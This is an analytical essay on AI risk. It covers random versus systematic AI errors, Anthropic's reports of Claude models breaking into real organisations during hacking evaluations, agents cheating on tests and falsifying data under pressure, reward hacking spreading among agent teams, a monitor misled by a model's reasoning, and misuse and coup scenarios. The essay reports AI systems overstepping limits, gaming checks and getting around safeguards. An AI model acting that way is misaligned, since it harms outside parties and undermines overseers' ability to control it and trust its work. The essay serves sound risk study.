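Hägele and colleagues ran these tests in the summer of 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. All of them are now well behind the best models. The tasks included answering graduate-level science questions, 5,700 general-knowledge questions, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its objectives. They also included fixing real software bugs, for which the researchers recorded which of the software's tests each attempted fix passed.

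On all these tasks, errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. Models think longer about hard questions, so difficulty alone might explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were substantially more incoherent, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. This doesn't prove that thinking longer causes the incoherence, since a long chain of reasoning may simply have room to justify more of the possible answers.

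The effect of model size varied between experiments. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were equally or less consistent, though the trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to that point, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was random. The researchers also report a survey in which separate groups of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but the survey measured only people's impressions.

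Averaging several attempts reduces random errors. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged and bias stayed the same, so averaging 32 answers would remove about 97% of the variance. But averaging can't undo an irreversible action that an agent has already taken, such as deleting a database.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal it was not trained to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

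Hägele and colleagues make an important exception for one kind of bias. Bias can come from a model that departs from its training objective, or from an objective that departs from what the developers wanted. As models improve, the first kind of bias and the variance may both shrink towards zero, leaving the second kind. The second kind hardly arose in the study because the tasks had clear right answers, so the forecast provides little evidence about Christiano's worry that developers reward high scores when they want real help. Hägele and colleagues say that their results make this sort of problem relatively more important.

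### What the critics said

The sharpest reply is RobertM's (2026) post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is incoherent, but it makes hardly any errors and could still be extremely capable. A commenter added that a good poker player varies their play on purpose, which the measure could count as incoherence.

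RobertM also thought the paper's summary put too much weight on the settings where larger models were less coherent. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, the larger models' errors were more coherent on four of five groups of questions. David Johnston, another commenter, pointed out that RobertM had exaggerated in the other direction in the original post, and RobertM corrected it.

One of the paper's authors accepted some of the criticism, writing that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would describe the measurement better. The author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence", and the accompanying blog post now describes the relationship between error-incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent.

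The paper also notes that it did not measure whether the errors within a single run are consistent with each other. This matters a great deal for takeover. Suppose a model attempts the same job ten times, adopts a different harmful plan each time, and follows each plan consistently to the end. Its error incoherence would be high, although every run would look like the steady pursuit of a goal. Amodei's rebellious personas could behave like this.

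Another problem is that a deceptive system might behave well whenever researchers measured it. Johnston replied that a highly competent system with a wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, so random failures count at least a little against the idea that AI will be like this. But even Johnston thought a well-calibrated summary would call the study "extremely weak evidence" about whether much more capable AI will be confused or scheming. That seems right for a forecast about future AI, though the finding about long reasoning is much firmer.

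### Four break-ins

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and published a much longer analysis.

All four began as exercises in which a model had to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models worked without the safeguards that normally block hacking, and each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

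| Model | What it did | How it described its target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then used credentials that leaked from one of the 15 systems that installed it | A simulation | Time ran out |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system after its own target had shut down | A simulation, until it recognised a real company | It stopped by itself |
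| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise | It lost access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally cut off its own target, then got into an outside machine and read someone's personal information | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget |

Random error explains only a little of this. All four runs of Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for the target, which in the Hot Mess paper's terms looks more like bias than variance. When Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, too often for the harm to be a rare error. That figure is probably higher than an ordinary test would give, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

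Chance played a larger role in whether a model stopped. The internal research model stopped attacking once it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic reran it from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would still be attacking after 100 actions in about 57% of cases (0.945¹⁰). If its decisions depend on each other, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

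The models also showed little sign of a lasting goal. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, no coordination with other agents, and no aim beyond the exercise. The Opus 4.6 version tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. A system that wanted access to computers for its own purposes would have had no reason to leave, but when Anthropic gave the internal model a working way to quit, the model always used it within four turns of finding that its target had gone.

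Such accidents are best described as reckless pursuit of a bounded task. Mythos 5 kept going despite evidence that it was acting on real systems. Separate copies of the model, shown the evidence one piece at a time, judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly described incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to admit the possibility but didn't significantly change what it did. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90% of the time when that was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns had followed. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. It looks like a short-lived version of the persistence that MIRI expects from systems that can finish hard tasks.

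In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now thinks it relied too much on what they wrote, and treats the behaviour as misalignment. It hasn't found a definite cause. But when it recreated part of an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face, none of its production models carried out the attack, while a version it had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. This result fits the exception in the Hot Mess paper, because a model rewarded for the wrong behaviour errs consistently.

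We can't infer from four incidents what share of all AI failures is random. Anthropic was looking for break-ins, so it would have missed an agent that drifted into French poetry. Still, the failures that did the most harm had a clear direction.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. It pressures agents to hit a performance target they can't reach honestly. In one of its 40 scenarios, an agent has to recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial but finds only 30 who qualify. One model dismissed the other 25 patients' results as data-entry errors and overwrote them. Across 12 models, the share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from 0% to 62.8%. The model with no violations was Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked the real company, so a clean record on one set of tests is only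 limited evidence that a model is safe.

### When one agent's cheat becomes the team's

If agents in a group fail independently, then when one fails, the others have a good chance of doing the job properly or noticing the mistake. Drexler worried that coupled services might behave in ways that none of them would alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested a simple case of this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models.

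The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests of their code was faulty. It rejected correct code, so they could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could still submit correct code or report the fault. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of each other's work, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid found that the difference came from one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said the system would accept any code that passed the tests agents could see. With an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when given this sentence, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

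When the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced cheating but didn't stop it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 (34%) of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated. Agents could still see from the rejected code how to pass the test.

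When agents copy one another, a rare slip can become a consistent failure. Suppose 16 agents each have an independent 7% chance of cheating. On average about one will cheat, and the chance that at least one does is 69% (1 − 0.93¹⁶). If the system accepts that agent's cheat and shows it to the other 15, and 94% of them copy it, about 15 of the 16 end up cheating. This can happen without any agent having a lasting goal, and the model would have looked mostly honest if its agents had been tested one at a time.

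Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nobody marked any of the work as accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

But the spread stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rate fell to 39%. The habit seems to depend mostly on what is in the agent's context, which makes it easier to remove than a goal.

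Warnings worked well if they came early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Models also differed, with Claude Opus 5.5 reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The study shows that cheating can spread quickly, but not how often this happens in companies that use teams of agents.

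### How much damage an accident can do

One natural limit on accidents of this kind is that they don't persist. Mythos 5 was preparing another malicious package when its time ran out, and the attempt ended there. A system with a lasting goal would have had a reason to prepare for its next chance. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as the four.

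Systems that don't conceal their actions are also easier to catch, and the software repository removed the malicious package within an hour. But detection can still fail. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic didn't find the January Opus 4.6 incident until August.

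Developers can also correct a fault after an accident. In the simulated exercise, where Mythos 5 caused severe harm in 82% of runs, the newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. This is the trial and error that Garfinkel and Shah rely on. It works as long as people can recover from the first accident, and so far the known harm has been modest.

AI systems that act quickly leave people less time to step in, and rare failures become common when the systems run at large scale. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and six turned out to be break-ins. At the same rate, a million such runs would produce about 43 break-ins. Ordinary use has safeguards that these tests lacked, so the rate there should be much lower, but it also involves far more runs.

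Running many copies of one model makes accidents worse if the copies share a weakness. Averaging 32 answers with independent errors leaves about 3% of the variance of a single answer, but if the errors of any two answers have a correlation of 0.5, about 52% remains (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 32). If agents controlled a thousand substations, independent faults would probably happen on different days, and engineers could deal with them one at a time. But if a single software update or misleading message set off the same fault in every substation, the whole grid could fail at once.

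The severity of an accident probably depends most on what the system controls. A system that doesn't persist in any goal can still cause a catastrophe if a few actions are enough and nobody can undo them, as with a reactor, a store of toxic chemicals or a weapon. Engineers have long protected such equipment with physical limits and by requiring a second person's approval, which work against random errors whatever their cause. Reckless agents are harder to guard against. When Anthropic tested how Mythos 5 would respond if a safeguard blocked its actions, the model often tried to get around it. Its attempts were simple, and Anthropic expects that the safeguard would have stopped them. A more capable agent that was equally reckless might succeed, even if it was only trying to finish its task.

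## Misuse: what a capable tool gives to attackers and defenders

An agent that only wants to finish its task can do serious harm by mistake, and it can do more if someone gives it a harmful task. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that a misused AI may work exactly as designed, and that the danger then comes from the person using it. Misuse therefore doesn't require an AI with goals, and the risk of misuse could stay the same even if takeover risk vanished. The effect on total risk depends on whether misuse would become more likely or would only be the largest danger left.

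### Skill for anyone who asks

Someone who wants to kill a great many people usually needs help from specialists, most of whom would refuse and some of whom would go to the police. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The three writers expect that similar groups could do far worse with help from AI.

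An AI system that does whatever it is asked would give attackers the skill and labour of specialists who might have refused to help on moral grounds. Suppose 1,000 people in the world want to cause mass deaths, and 1% of them have the necessary skill or can recruit it. If AI raises that share to 5%, the number of capable attackers goes from 10 to 50, although nobody has become more malicious. The risk from misuse would then be higher in absolute terms, as well as a larger share of the total risk.

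But this increase comes from the system's capability. A system with its own goals would be just as skilled, and it might help an attacker if that served its goals. A lack of goals makes misuse worse only if the goals would have led the system to refuse.

Today's leading models refuse many harmful requests, so it matters whether refusal is itself a stable aim. Suppose two models are asked to help with a weapon. The first refuses and waits for the next request. It is following a rule about its own conduct, much like Garfinkel's toy car that learns to leave its engine off. The second has the goal of reducing attacks in the world, and because it pursues that outcome over time, it might give the user useless advice while pretending to help, or resist being retrained to be more permissive. Developers can therefore keep the refusals without giving models long-term goals.

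However, anyone who gets hold of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can try to train its refusals away. The first model has no reason to resist this. The second does, but it has the same reason to resist its own developers. Some of the scheming that Shah finds less alarming consists of models protecting their refusals in this way. Removing the aim removes a possible obstacle to thieves, though probably a weak one, and gives the developers a model they can correct.

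A more basic problem is that a model often can't determine what a request is for. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a model asked to write a persuasive email, with no way to determine whether it is for marketing or fraud. They think this makes refusal training inherently brittle, because a model strict enough to refuse the fraudster would also refuse the marketer. Even a strong goal of preventing fraud wouldn't help a model that can't recognise fraud. Developers could give the model access to more of each user's personal information, but that would create new opportunities to steal it.

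Anthropic has run into the same difficulty in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the blocks by about 85% in August 2026 because they were stopping too much harmless work. Anthropic kept them for fields such as virology and toxicology.

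Safeguards can also be separate from the model's goals. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. A system with no goals could be sold the same way. The obedient-tool argument is therefore strongest where the developer has lost control of the model, because someone stole it or the developer published the weights.

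### More effort on both sides

Defenders can use the same tools, as Drexler noted, so more skilled attackers won't necessarily cause more harm. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides put in more effort. Their main example is the search for zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders don't.

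Suppose a piece of software has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that each side's discoveries are independent of the other's and that no new flaws appear in the meantime. Then:

expected zero days = *A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

The fraction (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N* is the chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw. With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the numbers look like this:

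| Flaws each side finds | Chance the defender missed a given flaw | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 25 | 75% | 19 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 75 | 25% | 19 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

At first, extra effort by both sides helps the attacker, because they mostly find different flaws. Once each side has found half the flaws, more effort helps the defender, who by then finds most of what the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

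Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in ground wars. A wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because attackers can go round it. France didn't extend the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany planned its 1940 attack to take advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that if France and Germany had both spent twice as much, the defence would have done notably better.

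But the shift towards defence doesn't always happen. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect it where defenders can eventually cover every line of attack and full coverage stops the attack. They doubt that missile defence could ever achieve such coverage. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting its target and defenders fire two at every missile, 1% of the missiles get through. One missile gets through out of 100, but ten get through out of 1,000, so the attacker keeps gaining as both sides build more. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work.

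They thought it was unclear whether AI that finds software flaws would favour attackers or defenders in the short term. More searching could help attackers for a while, but defenders benefit if everyone's tools tend to find the same flaws. In the long run, they expected defence to win if defenders could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appeared.

This model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but in practice someone also has to write and install a fix. Suppose defenders fix only a fraction *r* of the flaws they find before an attacker can use them. The number of usable flaws is then *A* × (1 − *rD* ÷ *N*). With equal effort, this number peaks when each side has found *N* ÷ 2*r* flaws. If *r* is one half, it peaks only when both sides have found every flaw, and the attacker is left with 50 usable flaws out of 100 instead of none. If *r* is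 one half or less, more searching by both sides never reduces the number of usable flaws.

### Software in 2026

By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, as the technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the surge to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

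The share of flaws that were exploited held steady, but their number seems to have roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 the year before to 1,400 (1.4% of 100,000). If AI had mainly turned up minor flaws that nobody wants to attack, the share should have fallen. The damage may not have doubled, since one exploited flaw can shut down a hospital and another can be a brief nuisance. Attackers may also have exploited some of the flaws before anyone recorded them, in which case the recording helped the defence.

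Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 security flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. A large company with its own engineers can keep up with fixing this many flaws, at least for now.

Others are finding it harder. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations a powerful model to secure their software. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that VulnCheck had examined the company's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers. That puts the fixed share at about 4%, far below one half. The share will probably rise as maintainers work through the reports, and attackers don't automatically learn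 of flaws reported privately.

Security flaws are fixed most slowly in the systems whose failure would do the most harm. Hendrycks and colleagues note that power and water systems can go unpatched for years or decades, because some have to run without interruption and others depend on software whose developer has gone out of business. Defenders have to deal with every flaw, since an attacker needs only one that they missed.

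Kapoor and Narayanan are more optimistic, and some history supports them. They point out in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), that automated tools have been better than people at finding certain flaws for years. Anyone could download these tools, but they became a standard part of defence, largely because defenders paid for their development and had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines in the early days of the internet. They don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default, and they worry especially about schools, hospitals and power grids.

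For computer crime, the evidence points to a real increase in opportunities for harm during the transition. How much defenders benefit later depends on how fast they can fix flaws. It is less clear whether any of this could cause a catastrophe. An attack on a power grid might, but the 2026 figures count flaws of every kind, not just those that could enable such an attack.

### Novices in the laboratory

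Biology worries people more because a pathogen can spread on its own after a small release. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment so far on how much AI helps beginners. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks to carry out tasks that together model part of the work of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

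Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Participants with AI made more progress at nearly every intermediate step, but they often got wrong answers on the harder material. Over the eight weeks, they came to see AI as less helpful. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

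So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Their best estimate from pooling all the tasks is that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A huge benefit to novices from the models of mid-2025 is therefore unlikely, but a modest one remains quite possible. The participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so a real attacker would face further obstacles.

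AI helped much more when the work was done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. Although the models had their usual safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed.

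Together, the two studies suggest that by mid-2025 AI had supplied much of the knowledge novices lacked but little of the practical skill. Both studies tested models that are now well over a year old. Later models make fewer of the mistakes that held the novices back, but nobody has published a trial of the same size using them.

### Experts and novel weapons

A novice with a chatbot may not be the most dangerous user. Anthropic's risk assessments distinguish two levels of model capability. At the lower level, a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. At the higher level, it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons of these kinds.

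In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", but its *Risk Report* (2026) had updated the higher threshold in the meantime, so the two verdicts may not be strictly comparable. In November, the company decided that Mythos 5.2 was still below the higher threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he doubted that the tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

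The company made these judgements about its own product while it had a commercial interest in releasing it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, calls for new tests and independent evaluation. The newest automated test that its reviewers knew of for the higher level dated from May.

There is also some evidence that trained scientists have tried to use AI to develop biological weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of such weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) adds that state-backed research groups were among the users. Such research can also support vaccine development, so the cases don't prove that anyone was building a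 weapon. But these users had the training that Hong's novices lacked, so we can infer little from the novices' failure in the laboratory about how much AI would help skilled users.

AI has probably increased the number of people who could attempt a biological attack. Whether it has increased the number of attacks that would succeed is unproven, and the increase could be anywhere from very small to serious.

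### Keep the tool away, or prepare for its use

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that technologies that can both help and harm should be spread widely if they benefit defenders more than attackers, and restricted if they benefit attackers more and the harm could be catastrophic. They would restrict AI that can engineer weapons of mass destruction, because cures take much longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread and because infrastructure goes unpatched for so long. They want states to track advanced AI chips, prevent the theft of model weights, and encourage AI companies to detect and block malicious users.

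Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prioritize resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from harm from any source. They would rather strengthen email filters than stop models from writing emails, and would guard against bioweapons by screening orders for dangerous materials. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, so some people will get around restrictions. Restrictions would also leave everyone dependent on a few models, and a weakness in one could be exploited everywhere.

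The two sides assume different attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues are thinking of terrorists and small pariah states that can't build an advanced model and so depend on getting access to someone else's. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that a determined attacker will get the model anyway, but will still have to obtain materials, use equipment or get past a security system, and that defenders can stop the attack at those steps.

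Each assumption fits some attackers better than others. A major state can train its own models, so restrictions would hardly slow it down. A lone amateur can't, but may not need to if a published model is good enough. Kapoor and Narayanan say published models are at most a few months behind the best ones. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in cybersecurity. Restrictions on the newest models therefore give defenders some time, and its value depends on how they use it.

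Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula illustrates the value of giving defenders a head start. If attackers and defenders each find 75 of 100 flaws, the attackers can expect about 19 zero days. If defenders get the better tool first, and find 75 flaws while attackers still find only 25, the number falls to about 6. But if a hospital finds only 25 flaws while attackers find 75, it rises to about 56. A head start helps those who get it, but a list of approved organisations can leave out the ones that most need help. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that giving defenders early access could tilt the balance their way, so the disagreement on this point is smaller than it looks.

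Narayanan and Kapoor's weakest claim is that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about bioweapons is already online. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants who had only the internet did far worse than those with AI, so AI clearly adds something. The laboratory trial gives Narayanan and Kapoor better support, because it suggests that the practical steps still stop most people. Hendrycks and colleagues are more convincing about the damage a successful attack could do. Someone who thinks even one engineered pandemic would be intolerable has good reason to accept restrictions that delay only some attackers.

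Resilience is also hard to put into practice. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US government has been poor at all of this. A president can much more easily order restrictions on a handful of companies. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments will therefore neglect the defences, and that the damage will be greater when a cheaper way to train models makes the restrictions useless.

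Both sides favour screening orders for synthetic DNA. Screening works whether the customer learned what to order from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague, and it doesn't require anyone to decide who may use a model. Neither side's approach does much about people who already control the best models and might use them to seize power.

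## Power concentration and loss of control without any AI seeking power

Unlike criminals and terrorists, who must first obtain a powerful model to misuse it, a president, a general or the head of an AI company may already have one. With obedient AI, such a person might take control of a country as completely as the machine in the paperclip story, even though the AI was not seeking power for itself. People might also lose control gradually, without anyone seizing it, as they hand decisions to machines. Shah admitted he kept forgetting this possibility. If either outcome could be as bad and as lasting as an AI takeover, AI without goals would rule out only one route to that kind of catastrophe.

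### Soldiers who never refuse

In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from this kind of dependence in their report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who seizes power, or keeps it illegally, needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, and both can refuse.
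2. Advanced AI could do much of this work, including fighting, surveillance and administration.
3. AI can be loyal to a few people in a way that a whole army seldom is.
4. A small group, or even one person, could therefore seize power with little human support, and would need little support to keep it.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which a few people could gain this advantage. A head of state could openly insist that military AI obey no one else. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and that loyalty could remain after the government buys the model or pass to successors the model helps build. A company's leaders could also keep the best models to themselves and have millions of copies work on hacking, strategy and new weapons.

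AI could make a coup easier by reducing the number of people who have to cooperate. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, and each has an independent 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 go along with it is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If AI replaces 17 of them, the chance that the other three all go along is 0.8³, or about 51%. Real commanders watch each other and tend to join whichever side they expect to win, so some coups succeed even though this kind of calculation would make them very unlikely. But a plotter who needs fewer people still faces fewer possible refusals.

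The risk of power concentration doesn't depend on AI having goals, and reliable obedience makes it worse. Training AI to follow instructions makes it less likely to act against its owners, but also more useful to an owner who wants to abolish elections. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend training models to refuse to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to the most powerful systems. But someone who controls a model's training can remove its refusals, so the protection depends largely on other people being able to see what that person does.

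The second step is the weakest. Even if AI could plan a coup, a ruler would need a great many drones and robots to hold a country without soldiers. Rival companies, other parts of the government and foreign states may also have AI of similar quality. The danger is therefore greatest if one group has a large lead or if the armed forces have already automated. The risk of an AI takeover would then rise too, because a plotter who replaces the soldiers also removes the people who could have stopped the AI.

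### Democracy when nobody needs workers

Even without a coup, the conditions that support democracy might weaken over generations. Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, points out that states have existed for about five thousand years and that dictatorship was the norm for nearly all of that time. Democracy has been spreading for only about two hundred years. Other trends that lasted about as long have reversed, including the rise of democracy in ancient Greece and witch-hunting in early modern Europe.

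To explain the recent spread, Garfinkel uses a theory from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Elites resist democracy because they would lose power, but they give way if they have less to fear from voters or more to fear from a revolt. Industrialization changed both, and Garfinkel thinks automation could change them back:

| What elites consider | Industrial society | After near-complete automation |
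|---|---|---|
| Revolts | Crowded cities and mass armies make them dangerous | Machines can suppress them |
| Strikes and resistance to conscription | They stop production and weaken the army | They have no effect |
| Demands to share out wealth | Factories are hard to divide, and incomes are less unequal than in farming societies | Incomes are very unequal, and sharing them out disrupts little |
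| Spending on schools | Owners gain skilled workers | Owners gain nothing |

Garfinkel put the chance at about 80% that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now, assuming people and states still exist. One reader replied that this estimate required knowing how often two-century trends reverse, and suggested staying closer to 50% until somebody had counted. Garfinkel warns that such theories are very hard to confirm and leave out culture. His argument also depends on AI replacing nearly all human labour, since workers in even a few essential jobs could still strike.

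On the podcast Hear This Idea, Garfinkel explained why this sort of change may be harder to prevent than AI that gets out of control. Nearly everyone wants AI to do what they ask, so others will adopt any reliable way to ensure this. But whoever replaces workers first gains an advantage over those who hold back. Farming states took land from hunter-gatherers, and countries that hesitated to industrialize became easier to colonize. An agreement to hold back would have to last indefinitely, and Garfinkel found it completely plausible that nobody can do much about some of these long-run effects.

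A return to dictatorship would be terrible, but most people in recorded history have lived under one. Whether it would be as bad as an AI takeover depends a good deal on whether it could end. Dictatorships have ended when rulers died, lost wars or lost the loyalty of their guards. A ruler with automated guards could not lose power in that last way, and could program them to obey a chosen heir after the ruler's death. Foreign rivals could still defeat the regime, unless one state came to dominate the rest. The case that automation threatens democracy is therefore stronger than the case that it would make dictatorship permanent.

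### How influence drains away

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that eventually nobody might be in charge, not even the elites who keep control in Garfinkel's account. Economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more. It is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

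People earn wages for useful work, and those wages let them buy things. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and labour has received about 60% of that output for over a century. If AI does the work, income no longer goes mainly to workers, and businesses have less reason to produce what workers want. Companies that insist on human oversight may lose to faster competitors that don't. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which gives employers even more reason to replace them.

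Culture has a cruder safeguard, in that an ideology that ruins its believers tends to die out with them. If AI systems also write, choose and pass on ideas, a harmful idea can spread without relying on healthy people to pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney became part of the training data for later models, and a few lines of text could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

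States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes from AI companies to one funded by oil. Such "rentier states" depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

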